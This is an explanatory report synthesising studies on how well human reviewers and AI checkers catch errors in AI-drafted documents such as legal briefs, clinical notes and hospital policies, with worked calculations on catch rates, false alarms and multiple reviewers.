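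### A person whose only job is the check

Authors add missing details when someone asks for them precisely, according to a randomised trial at BMJ Open (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020, *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*). All 24 manuscripts went through ordinary peer review. For 12 of them, a PhD student who knew CONSORT well also checked eight items and wrote specific requests with examples, which the editor sent to the authors.

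The manuscripts with a dedicated checker ended up with 1.43 more adequate items out of eight (95% interval 0.31 to 2.58), after adjustment for their starting quality. That estimate includes assumed scores for six rejected manuscripts. The 18 that authors revised show the effect more directly:

| | Inadequate items before review | Inadequate items after revision | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
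| With a dedicated checker | 2.99 of 8 | 0.55 of 8 | 82% |
| Ordinary review only | 2.54 of 8 | 2.10 of 8 | 17% |

Each row covers only nine manuscripts, but the figures are close to the 84% and 19% that Chauvin and colleagues found, though the two studies measured different things. Together, the studies make it fairly likely that a dedicated check catches most omissions from a known list and that ordinary review catches about a fifth.

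The student spent an average of 87 minutes per manuscript checking eight items and writing the requests. That is most of the time that the BMJ's reviewers spent on an entire review.

Adding a specialist can help too. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis, pooled two randomised trials in which a Spanish medical journal added a statistician to the usual reviewers. Across 105 manuscripts, the addition raised the revised papers' quality scores by an average of 0.58 standard deviations (95% interval 0.19 to 0.98). The average paper with a statistician would score higher than about 72% of papers without one. Two trials of reviewing with a reporting checklist gave a smaller gain of 0.19 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

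These scores do not count errors, so they can't be converted into a catch rate. The statistician and the PhD student were also extra readers, so the trials can't separate the effect of their expertise from the effect of adding a reader. The journal *Trials* uses specialist reviewers for protocols, and its editorial *The SPIRIT Checklist* notes that they often find problems other reviewers have not mentioned.

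Chauvin and colleagues suggest that junior reviewers could check completeness first, so that senior reviewers can concentrate on what needs expertise. In a hospital, a junior pharmacist could complete the form before the chief pharmacist reads the policy. The chief pharmacist should still read the whole document, because auditors did worse when told to look for only one kind of error.

### Training

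The 2016 meta-analysis covers five comparisons of trained and untrained reviewers. The training included workshops, self-teaching, mentoring and feedback from editors. Overall, it did not improve the quality of reviews, but the results varied and the confidence interval was wide, so some kinds of training may help a little. This fits the BMJ trial, in which reviewers given a day's training caught about one more error in nine than untrained reviewers on the next paper, with a smaller gain on the one after.

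COBPeer's users got only 60% of their training exercises fully right, yet they caught most of the problems in real manuscripts. The form may have helped more than the training did, although users also received feedback on their mistakes.

Teaching people how a particular system fails may work better than teaching them how to review. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people selected job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those warned that the system could make errors checked its advice more thoroughly than those given only general information. Across all participants, those who checked more also chose more suitable applicants.

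Kupfer and colleagues also describe experiments with simulated industrial processes, in which people who saw the automated system fail during training relied on it less afterwards. But the physicians in Pakistan still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors, even after 20 hours of AI training, so general lessons about AI are probably not enough. A short session in which reviewers look for real errors from their own drafting tool seems worth trying.

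### Having to answer for a decision

Kupfer and colleagues told a third group that they were responsible for the selection decision. Unexpectedly, this group did not check the AI's advice more than the group given general information. But in an earlier flight-simulator experiment they cite, people relied less blindly on automation when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

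The difference may come from what people expected to happen afterwards. Someone who will have to explain a decision has a reason to collect evidence for it, but a sentence telling people they are responsible may be easy to ignore. If so, a signature box would prompt less checking than a short meeting in which the signatory has to show which sources she opened.

The 2016 meta-analysis of peer review pooled trials in which journals told some reviewers that the authors or other reviewers would learn their names. The reviewers who were told this wrote reviews that were only 0.14 standard deviations better, and the time they spent did not clearly change.

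These reviewers also had 44% lower odds of recommending rejection, perhaps because some did not want to offend the authors. A signatory who answers mainly to a manager waiting for the document may also become more willing to approve it, so it matters who asks for the explanation.

Being watched may have a similar effect to being accountable. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* tested whether filming people would stop them from missing rare targets. Filming improved detection overall but did not reduce the extra misses caused by rarity, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

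Accountability can make people check more items, but it can't give them knowledge they lack, so it should help most with fabricated citations.

### Sanctions and the rising number of court cases

Lawyers who file fabricated citations risk fines and suspension. Yet the number of US decisions in Charlotin's database that involve lawyers has risen every year since 2023.

This doesn't prove that sanctions fail, because lawyers were also using AI more. Suppose that the number of drafts with fabricated citations grows tenfold while sanctions halve the share that lawyers miss (all these figures are invented):

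- first year: 1,000 faulty drafts × 20% missed = 200 faulty filings
- second year: 10,000 faulty drafts × 10% missed = 1,000 faulty filings

Faulty filings rise fivefold even though lawyers have become twice as good at avoiding them. Without that improvement, there would have been 2,000. Recorded cases could rise even faster if judges and opponents have started to look for fakes.

Similarly, the recent fall in Charlotin's quarterly counts doesn't prove that sanctions work, since better AI models may simply invent fewer cases.

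The threat of sanctions probably has only a limited effect. Charlotin records a professional sanction in about a fifth of the US entries involving lawyers, and many fake citations probably go unnoticed. The threat of a fine also does little to make a lawyer check citations if she wrongly believes that her software has already checked them.

Researchers could test the effect of sanctions by comparing courts that toughen their rules at different times. New York's model rule may allow this, because it binds only the courts that adopt it. Researchers would have to search all filings for fabricated citations, since the courts with the strictest rules may also be the most likely to notice them. They would also need to know how much lawyers in each court use AI.

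### False threats at airport checkpoints

Airport screeners look for weapons they almost never see. To keep them alert, many airports use threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag and then tells screeners whether they found it.

The system also measures each screener's performance. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test if they find too few of the false threats. At the European airport they studied, screeners found 88% of the false threats.

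The best recent evidence that planted targets improve alertness comes from Becker and colleagues, who asked students to search for two rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, 81 students searched 150 ordinary displays with and without 50 extra displays that always contained a target. The extra displays raised the detection rate for targets in the ordinary displays from 68.7% to 74.4%, so students missed 18% fewer of them. False alarms stayed below 2%. However, students had to search a third more displays and took about 5% longer to decide that a display had no target.

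The benefit was limited to the kinds of target the researchers planted. In another experiment, students got better at finding a letter that appeared in every extra display, but not at finding one that never appeared in them.

Becker and colleagues also cite research in which threat detection improved at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that had not. Feedback without planted targets seems less useful. *When experience does not promote expertise*, which studied checks for fake identity documents, found no evidence that feedback stops people missing rare fakes.

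Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reported less encouraging results. They used artificial images to compare ordinary double reading with a system in which one person read each image but also saw many planted targets. Each reader saw the same number of images under both systems. In the more realistic of two experiments, planted targets increased both detection and false alarms, but did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell targets from harmless spots. They did not recommend a clinical trial.

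Their study had only seven pairs of initial readers per experiment, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The workloads were also less equal than they appear. When the researchers planted extra targets among the images in the first experiment, readers took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had none, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading.

If planting errors mainly makes people more willing to report a problem, it could still be useful for sign-off. A pharmacist can rule out a false alarm about a dose in a minute by checking the drug label, while a missed error could harm a patient. The trade-off would be worse for a claim that takes an hour to verify.

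A high score on planted threats doesn't guarantee good performance with real ones. Screeners judged that 34% of the test images in Riz à Porta and colleagues' study had visual flaws or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Some screeners may learn to spot the fakes. In 2015, undercover testers got weapons or explosives past US screeners 95% of the time, according to Good Morning America. That was a different kind of test in a different country, so the result can't be compared directly with the 88%.

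*Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), also found that US airports had submitted incomplete test results in every year from 2009 to 2014. The agency that runs US screening later concluded that the false threats kept staff vigilant but did not help it design training.

### Planting errors in documents

There seems to be no published trial of planted errors in live document sign-off. A hospital that wanted to try it could proceed as follows:

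1. Staff collect real errors from the AI tool's earlier drafts, including omissions.
2. Someone other than the reviewer adds one or more of these errors to a copy of some new drafts and records each change.
3. The reviewer corrects the copy and approves it provisionally.
4. Software compares the result with the record and shows the reviewer what she missed.
5. Staff transfer her genuine corrections to the clean original, and she signs that version.

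The last step is essential because a wrong dose planted in a policy, unlike the false gun in an airport test, doesn't disappear when the test ends and could reach a ward. Restoring the right number may not be enough, because the reviewer could have changed another passage to match the planted dose. Lawyers would have to finish the whole process before filing a brief.

The planted errors should cover every kind that matters, since Becker and colleagues found no benefit for targets they never planted. If a hospital planted only wrong doses, its pharmacists might get better at checking numbers but not at noticing a missing kidney test. The number of errors should also vary, so a reviewer who finds one can't assume she has finished.

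Reviewers can know that some drafts contain planted errors, as Chen and Howe's participants did, as long as they do not know which ones. But planting errors too often would make the measured catch rate less realistic, because people are better at finding common errors than rare ones.

Measuring one reviewer's catch rate precisely would take a long time. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her catch rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from 36% to 81%. If she catches 60 of 100, the interval narrows to 50–70%. Someone who signs a few policies a year will never see that many planted errors, so a hospital would do better to combine the results of all its reviewers and estimate a catch rate for each kind of error.

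The hospital could test whether planting errors also improves review by planting them, for several months, in the drafts checked by a randomly chosen half of its reviewers. It could then give both groups the same test drafts, with new errors, and compare how many errors each group catches, how many false alarms it raises and how long it takes.

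## Automated checks used alongside a human reviewer

An automated checker can look up every citation in a draft, which few reviewers do. But it misses some errors and flags some correct passages, so its value depends partly on how the reviewer responds to its flags.

### Five kinds of citation error

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested AI checkers on LePhantomCite, a collection of 1,300 short legal texts. One thousand are excerpts from US appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers planted citation errors in half of them. The other 300 are AI-written statements of what a court decided, and only 42 of those are correct.

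The checker with the highest catch rate used GPT-5, a model from August 2025. It could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. The table shows its results in early tests and in the later paper. The early results come from the same researchers' article *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

| Planted error | Caught in early tests | Caught in later tests |
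|---|---|---|
| Case that does not exist | 100% | over 80% |
| Name of one case with the reference of another | 97.1% | over 80% |
| Quotation with a word or two changed | 82.6% | 95.2% |
| Real case cited for something it does not say | 84.0% | 83.2% |
| Wrong page reference | 18.2% | 52.8% |
| All errors | 82.8% | 84.4% |

To check a page reference, the tool needs a copy of the opinion with the official page numbers, which for many cases only the paid databases Westlaw and LexisNexis have. About a fifth of the opinions that the checkers retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. Liu and colleagues therefore attribute the 18.2% to missing information rather than to the model. This explanation is convincing for opinions without page numbers, since a human reader couldn't find page 514 in them either. But GPT-5 also produced the later figure of 52.8%, so something other than the model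 must have changed, such as the search software or the test items. A law firm that connected a checker to its own Westlaw subscription would presumably get better results.

Limited access also causes false alarms. The test texts included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged 66% of these as errors, and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

Overall, only 41% of GPT-5's flags pointed to a planted error. Liu and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, which caught fewer errors but was right 76% of the time when it flagged something. For every 100 planted errors, the results work out at roughly:

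- GPT-5: 84 errors caught, 122 false alarms
- Claude Opus 4.8: 63 errors caught, 20 false alarms

A lawyer looking for invented cases might prefer GPT-5, because a quick search is enough to rule out each false alarm. For misrepresented cases, ruling out a false alarm could mean rereading a court opinion, so the checker that raises fewer of them may be more useful.

Some of the false alarms were probably real errors. GPT-5 found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as citing volume 216 of a law report instead of volume 276. The researchers had not planted these mistakes, so their scoring would count them as false alarms.

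Full briefs will be harder to check than these excerpts, which typically contain two citations. GPT-5 could take up to 30 steps per excerpt, and it ran out of steps in over a third of the misses the researchers analysed. The longest brief they collected has more than 1,000 citations, so a firm would have to split it into parts and pay for far more computing.

### When none of the options is right

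Newer models can still accept a real case that doesn't fit the passage citing it. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave AI models passages from court opinions with the description of a cited case removed. The models had to choose the missing description from five real ones or answer "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the correct description with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was the correct answer.

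Six text-generating models chose a wrong description in 38–86% of the questions that had no correct one. They included recent models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, but all were cheap, and Demir kept their reasoning to a minimum. Stronger models might do much better. The most cautious system, Jev, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, was wrong 30% of the time, but it also answered "none" to 26% of the questions that did have a correct description.

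Demir halved the number of wrong citations by accepting the best text-generating model's answer only when a probability-based model agreed. The remaining questions went to a person, so the method takes some of reviewers' time.

### Numbers and reasoning

A checker can find some substantive errors by comparing parts of the same document. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to an AI conference. One error changed the speed-up in the abstract to 2.5-fold but left it at 2.25-fold in the results. Alharbi confirmed that a reader could detect each error from the manuscript.

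When Alharbi asked two AI models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, for an ordinary review, they caught 12.1% of the errors. Also telling them to compare the abstract with the results and the figures with their descriptions raised this to 22.2%. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures the models had never received. Both models are well behind current ones, so the rates are out of date. The near-doubling is more likely to remain relevant, and it suggests that an organisation should tell its checker exactly what to compare.

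Litvak got much higher detection rates with newer models and different errors. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the 100 errors planted in psychology papers, for about 30 cents per paper, while the weakest system, a commercial review tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) also found that models catch different errors. It compared Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and a group of cheaper models. Only about a third of the planted errors that at least one of these caught were caught by all three.

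A reviewer would have to read many comments to benefit from this. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about 51 per paper, to find seven planted errors in each. The 11 versions Litvak lists made about 3,600 comments in total, many presumably duplicates. Litvak didn't check how many of the other comments were right, and some may have been about real flaws in the original papers.

Checking figures against a source may be easier for current models. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a reviewer of short AI-drafted briefs on company accounts, with a tool for looking up each figure. In one comparison, covering 20 sets of accounts, the paper found no wrong figures in Sonnet's own drafts or in drafts by the cheaper Claude Haiku after Sonnet had reviewed them. That is encouraging, but the comparison can't show how much the review contributed because neither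 group had any errors left.

### Real mistakes in published papers

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used AI to plant 1,164 contradictions in conference papers. Their review system caught more than 70% of those in a paper's main claims, and fewer in minor details. When they tried it on papers withdrawn because of a known error, it identified that error in only 16% of cases, or 26% if a similar criticism counted. The system was designed for AI papers, and the withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and physics, which may explain part of the drop.

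Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, searched 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and faulty proofs. Their AI Correctness Checker uses GPT-5 twice, first to list possible mistakes and then to remove false alarms. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. One paper, for example, said a dataset had 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million.

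The researchers examined 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. They chose these papers from those where the checker had reported a potentially serious mistake, so the confirmed share might differ in other papers. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, though the researchers judged that 86 could affect a paper's results or mislead readers.

To measure the catch rate, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker caught 60%. If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain six or seven objective mistakes, and the checker would find about four of them. All of these papers had passed peer review, so even a checker that misses 40% of mistakes could catch many that human reviewers miss.

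### Listing the facts first

Every system in Litvak's test missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. Fox and colleagues studied this weakness in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They took accurate notes of medical consultations and removed one known fact from each, then gave AI models the transcript and the note.

In one test, the researchers measured how often a model scored the faulty note below the complete one, where guessing would give 50%. Across eight versions of the test, models did so 50–63% of the time for omissions and 79–94% of the time for false or added statements. When they judged one note at a time, as in real use, the models did little better than chance. The version that flagged the most faulty notes caught 42% of them but also flagged 32% of the complete ones. Rewording the question and taking a vote among eight answers didn't solve the problem.

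Detection improved when the researchers replaced the open question "is anything missing?" with a series of specific ones. One of the notes they used lacked a patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. Their method would deal with such a note as follows:

1. An AI model reads only the transcript and lists the medically important facts, including "allergic to clindamycin".
2. Another model removes duplicates and anything the transcript doesn't support, then grades each remaining fact by importance. It grades the allergy as critical.
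3. A model checks whether the note contains each fact, and finds that the allergy is absent.
4. Because a critical fact is absent, the software flags the note and names the allergy.

This method flagged 24.6% of the faulty notes and 2.7% of the complete ones. A cheaper alternative put the same procedure into a single prompt and gave the model more room to reason. It flagged 36.9% of the faulty notes and 6.2% of the complete ones, but gave only a score, so the doctor would have to reread the note to find out what was missing. The first method caught 40% of the omissions graded critical, and the single prompt caught 59%.

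The specific questions probably help because they give the model something to look for, much as COBPeer's questions did for human reviewers. The final rule also matters because it responds to any missing critical fact, not to the share of facts the note covers. A transcript yields about 38 facts, so one omission barely changes that share, which averaged 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for faulty ones.

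Neither method worked well when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when the examination section left out a finding that the diagnosis mentioned. The single prompt caught 4 of 57 such omissions, and the longer method caught none. The single prompt also needed adjusting for real notes from commercial products. It flagged any note that scored below 10 out of 10, which included 44% of the real notes in which the researchers had found no error.

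For the hospital policy on blood thinners, the checker could take its list of facts from the drug's label. The list would include the kidney test before the first dose, and the checker would report that the policy doesn't mention it. The checker would miss the omission if staff gave it only a guideline that also left out the test, so someone still has to choose the right sources.

### False alarms when errors are rare

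A checker that seems accurate can be wrong most of the time when it flags something. Suppose that it catches 90% of faulty documents and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. The share of its flags that are right then depends on how many documents are faulty:

| Faulty documents per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
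| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The checker is equally good in all three rows, but the last row has many more sound documents for it to flag by mistake.

*Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI checker on 1,000 real radiology reports that physicians had not marked as wrong. The checker flagged 191 reports, but only 12 of them (6%) contained an error. Many of the false alarms came from headers, such as when the checker flagged two legitimate dates as a contradiction.

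The researchers then had a small model remove the irrelevant sections and split the main model's work into two steps, one to find possible errors and one to recheck them. This version flagged 88 reports, and 14 of them (16%) contained an error. If a radiologist needs a minute to judge each flag, the review time per genuine error falls from 16 minutes to about 6. That seems worth the time for an error that could affect treatment, though perhaps not for a minor slip. Nobody reviewed the unflagged reports, so the share of errors the checker catches is unknown.

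AI papers contain several mistakes each, while fewer than 2% of the radiology reports had a known error, so Bianchi and colleagues' 83% doesn't mean that their checker was five times as good as Kim and colleagues'. Planted-error tests can mislead in the same way, because researchers usually plant far more errors than a real document contains.

The share of an omission checker's flags that are right depends heavily on how common omissions are. If the test results carry over and 15% of notes have an omission, roughly the share that Fox and colleagues found in commercial products, about half of the single prompt's flags would be right. If only 1% of notes have an omission, 6% of its flags would be right. A drafting tool that makes fewer omissions could therefore make the same checker much more annoying to use.

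### Trust in the checker

Kim and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms lead radiologists to ignore later warnings. Reviewers may instead trust a checker too much if it is usually right, since automation bias can apply to a checker as well as to a draft. They may follow up its flags and assume that everything else is correct.

Suppose that a reviewer catches 40% of errors alone, and that her misses are unrelated to the checker's. Suppose also that she corrects every error it flags. (These rates are invented.)

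| Checker's catch rate | She still reads everything as carefully | She looks only at the flags |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 55% | 25% |
| 70% | 82% | 70% |

With the weaker checker, a reviewer who relies on the flags catches fewer errors than she would with no checker. The same could happen with a strong checker for the kinds of error it handles badly. If it reliably finds invented cases, a lawyer may stop reading the real ones and miss more cases that don't support the argument they are cited for.

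How a tool presents its findings can affect whether reviewers rely on it too much. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. People relied too much on an AI assistant when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and relied on it more appropriately when it showed only search results and quotations from sources. This suggests that a checker should show the reviewer the relevant passage of the drug label next to the dose in the draft, rather than a green tick.

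### Person, tool and both together

Some studies test human reviewers and an automated tool separately but don't combine them. For example, *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports that in Gertz and colleagues' test with radiology reports, GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the planted errors and senior radiologists caught 89.3%. Those figures can't show whether a radiologist using GPT-4 would have caught more than 89.3%.

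One relevant experiment comes from the courts. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the company that bought the debt can ask for a default judgment, which it wins without a trial. Court staff in Los Angeles first check the paperwork against more than a dozen legal requirements, in about four minutes per case. They seem to miss many defects. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 92 randomly chosen requests, all of which the court had granted, and found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment.

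The researchers built an assistant that marks whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the evidence. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave them up to ten minutes per case, some with the assistant and some without. The table shows how often each group's decisions matched those of the researchers' trained annotators.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
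|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average of all seven requirements | 88% | 93% | 94% |

Students who used the assistant were clearly more accurate than those who didn't, and 26% faster. They did better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the differences were so small that they could be due to chance.

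These are rates of correct decisions, not catch rates. The paper's other figures imply that students working alone caught 67 of 89 defects (75%) and those with the assistant caught 75 (84%). Wrong rejections on the same requirements fell from about 128 to 70 with the assistant. The assistant therefore helped more by preventing wrong rejections than by revealing defects. Students using it caught most of its mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right.

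Jain and colleagues found a clearer advantage for combining people and AI. In their test of 1,918 sentences, the shares judged correctly were:

- one person: 75.1%
- a majority vote of several people: 80.6%
- the AI system: 87.7%
- the AI system, with people deciding where it was unsure: 89.3%
- the same, with people also seeing the evidence it had found: 91.3%

The last arrangement made 29% fewer mistakes than the AI system alone because people did better on the 280 sentences where the system was least confident. They judged 71% of these correctly, compared with 60.5% for the system. The participants were online workers without special training in fact-checking, so experts might reduce mistakes further.

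In that arrangement, however, nobody looked at the other 85% of the sentences. A lawyer who must vouch for a whole brief can't skip most of it, but she could spend more time on the passages where the checker's confidence is low.

The evidence is mixed on whether a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 review which found that the pair often does worse, and that people struggle to add value when the AI is more accurate than they are. An organisation that already requires a human signature only needs to know whether the person does better with the tool than without it. In Worledge and colleagues' experiment, people did better with it.

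The order of work may matter too. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less blindly on AI advice when they had to make their own decision before seeing it. A pharmacist could review the policy and record her corrections before opening the checker's list. This would take longer, but it would show the hospital what she and the checker had each caught alone.

The hospital would need to repeat that comparison from time to time. As participants in Jain and colleagues' study gained practice, even showing them evidence stopped helping, and the assistant's more leading advice made them less accurate.

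## How many errors remain after one or more sign-offs

People who rely on a signed document may care more about whether it contains any serious error than about the average number of errors left, since a single wrong dose in a hospital policy can harm a patient.

### The chance that no serious error remains

Suppose that serious errors occur at random, with an average of m per draft, and that the reviewer has the same chance c of catching each one. She then leaves an average of m(1 − c) errors. By the Poisson formula, which gives the probabilities for counts of random events, the chance that none remains is:

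P(no errors remain) = e^(−m(1 − c))

The table uses a catch rate of 30%, about what the BMJ's peer reviewers and the physicians with AI-drafted replies achieved.

| Average serious errors per draft | Drafts without any | Signed documents without any |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 87% |

Review adds only four or five percentage points in either case. The most it can add at this catch rate is 13 points, when drafts average about 1.2 errors.

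Both rows could describe the same AI system. If it makes one serious error every ten pages, a 40-page specification contains four on average and a two-page policy contains 0.2.

The quality of the draft therefore matters more than the review. A drafting tool that makes 30% fewer errors improves the final document as much as a reviewer who catches 30% of them, and error rates can differ by far more than 30% between tools and between documents. If drafts average four errors, a reviewer would have to catch 95% of them to give a document an 82% chance of being error-free, while 25–50% seems realistic for ordinary sign-off. Reviewing the poor draft is still worthwhile, because it removes an average of 1.2 errors, compared with 0.06 from the good one.

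Zhou and colleagues counted both the clinically significant errors in dictated clinical notes and the notes that contained at least one, so their data allow a rough check of the formula.

| Version of the note | Average errors per note | Faulty notes according to the formula | Faulty notes in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 2.16 | 88% | 64% |
| After the transcriptionist's corrections | 0.19 | 17% | 15% |
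| After the physician's signature | 0.10 | 9% | 8% |

The formula predicts too many faulty notes because real errors cluster. One unclear recording may produce ten errors while several clear ones produce none. The discrepancy is small when errors are rare, so the 87% is probably more reliable than the 6%.

The 87% may also be slightly too high because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The catch rate for the better drafts may therefore be below 30%. If it were 15%, about 84% of the signed documents would be free of serious errors.

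A document may still contain errors even after a reviewer has made many corrections. A reviewer who catches 30% of errors misses an average of 2.3 for each one she catches. If she corrects 30 errors in a year, the documents she signed that year probably still contain about 70.

### Adding reviewers

If k reviewers each independently catch a share c of the errors, they leave (1 − c)^k of them. Two reviewers who each catch 30% would leave 49% of the errors, and three would leave 34%. Leaving less than 5% would take nine reviewers.

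Real reviewers usually leave more, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose that a set of drafts contains 100 errors. Each reviewer has a 60% chance of catching any of the 50 easy ones and a 10% chance of catching any of the 50 hard ones, so the average catch rate is 35%. That average suggests that two reviewers would leave 0.65², or 42%, of the errors. In fact they would leave 48.5%:

- easy errors: 50 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8 remain
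- hard errors: 50 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 40.5 remain

The second reviewer mostly finds easy errors that the first has already found. For two reviewers, the general rule is:

share left = (1 − average catch rate)² + variance of the catch rate across errors

Here the variance is 0.25², which accounts for the extra 6 percentage points. The gap widens with each further reviewer.

| Number of reviewers | Left if all errors are equally hard | Left if half are easy and half are hard |
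|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 42% | 49% |
| 3 | 27% | 40% |
| 5 | 12% | 30% |

The same thing seems to have happened with the railway specification in Schneider, Tsai and Martin's *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (1992), where nine teams each found about 35% of the errors but together found only 78%. Those figures would fit if no team could find about a fifth of the errors and each team caught about 45% of the rest. Other mixtures would fit too, but if this one is right, a tenth team would have found almost nothing new.

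Choosing reviewers with different strengths can reverse the effect. If the errors that are hard for one reviewer are easy for the other, two reviewers leave 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%, of the errors, which is less than the 42% expected if their misses were unrelated. This may be why audit pairs of different ranks did better than pairs of the same rank.

### Whether people relax when someone else also checks

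These calculations assume that reviewers work as hard together as they would alone. People sometimes put less effort into a task because others share it, which psychologists call social loafing.

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), 60 people searched noisy images for a letter E that rarely appeared. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two but could not see their partner's results.

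People who worked alone found 39.8% of the targets, so two of them would be expected to find about 65% between them if their misses were unrelated. The supposed team members searched for about as long, and when Cymek combined their results in pairs, the pairs had found 70.9%. They showed no sign of loafing, and the two inspectors' misses seem to have been almost unrelated. This may be because every target was the same letter, whereas errors in a document vary much more in difficulty.

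In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that they thought their partner had made, but Cymek had scripted them to be perfect for the first three quarters of the task and absent in the last. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. In the last quarter, however, they found 34% of the targets, about the same as people who worked alone (36%).

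Knowing that another check will follow does not seem to make people careless. The first inspectors in that experiment took slightly longer than people who worked alone, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Cymek also cites a study of ultrasonic images in which people who expected a second inspection found as many flaws as those who did not.

Checkers seem more likely to relax when someone reliable has already checked the document. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, studied people who checked a document for errors. According to Cymek, the second person spent less time and missed more errors if the first was highly reliable, but not if the first was less reliable.

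A reliable machine can have the same effect. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects on circuit boards. Half received boards with 91 of the 96 defects already marked, supposedly by a robot. They found an average of 3.3 of the five unmarked defects, while the other half, who saw no marks, found 4.2 of the same five.

Both groups looked at almost all of each board and took their time, so the students with the robot probably paid less attention to what they saw. An auditor could not detect this kind of lapse from a log showing that a reviewer had opened every page of a document. The robot and student together still left fewer than two of the 96 defects undetected, because the robot missed few.

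The results are more worrying when people have other work to do. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated system alongside other tasks. Individuals who shared the monitoring with a partner found 25% fewer failures than those who worked alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. This drop disappeared when people expected feedback on their own performance. An organisation with two signatories could copy this by recording what each found separately.

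It also matters whether the two people check separately. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to look for misrouted trains, and independent checks were more accurate than joint ones. In practice, double checks are rarely independent. Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks* (2024) describes a study by Westbrook and colleagues in which staff carried out more than 90% of the required double checks on medication, but only 1% of the checks were independent.

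A second reviewer who checks less carefully is still better than none. One reviewer who catches 30% of the errors leaves 70%. Adding a second who catches 20% of the remaining errors reduces that to 56%, compared with 49% if the second also caught 30%.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two independent reviews of the same draft also give some information about what both reviewers missed. Suppose that one reviewer finds six errors, another finds five, and three of these are the same. The second reviewer found three of the first one's six errors, which suggests that she catches about half of all errors. If so, her five errors are about half of the total, which must be about ten:

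estimated total = (found by first × found by second) ÷ found by both = (6 × 5) ÷ 3 = 10

Together they found eight different errors, so about two remain. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a later catch.

With so few errors, the estimate is fragile. The estimated total would be 15 if the reviewers had found two errors in common instead of three, and 7.5 if they had found four. False alarms also have to be removed first, because the reviewers are unlikely to share them, so they would raise the estimate.

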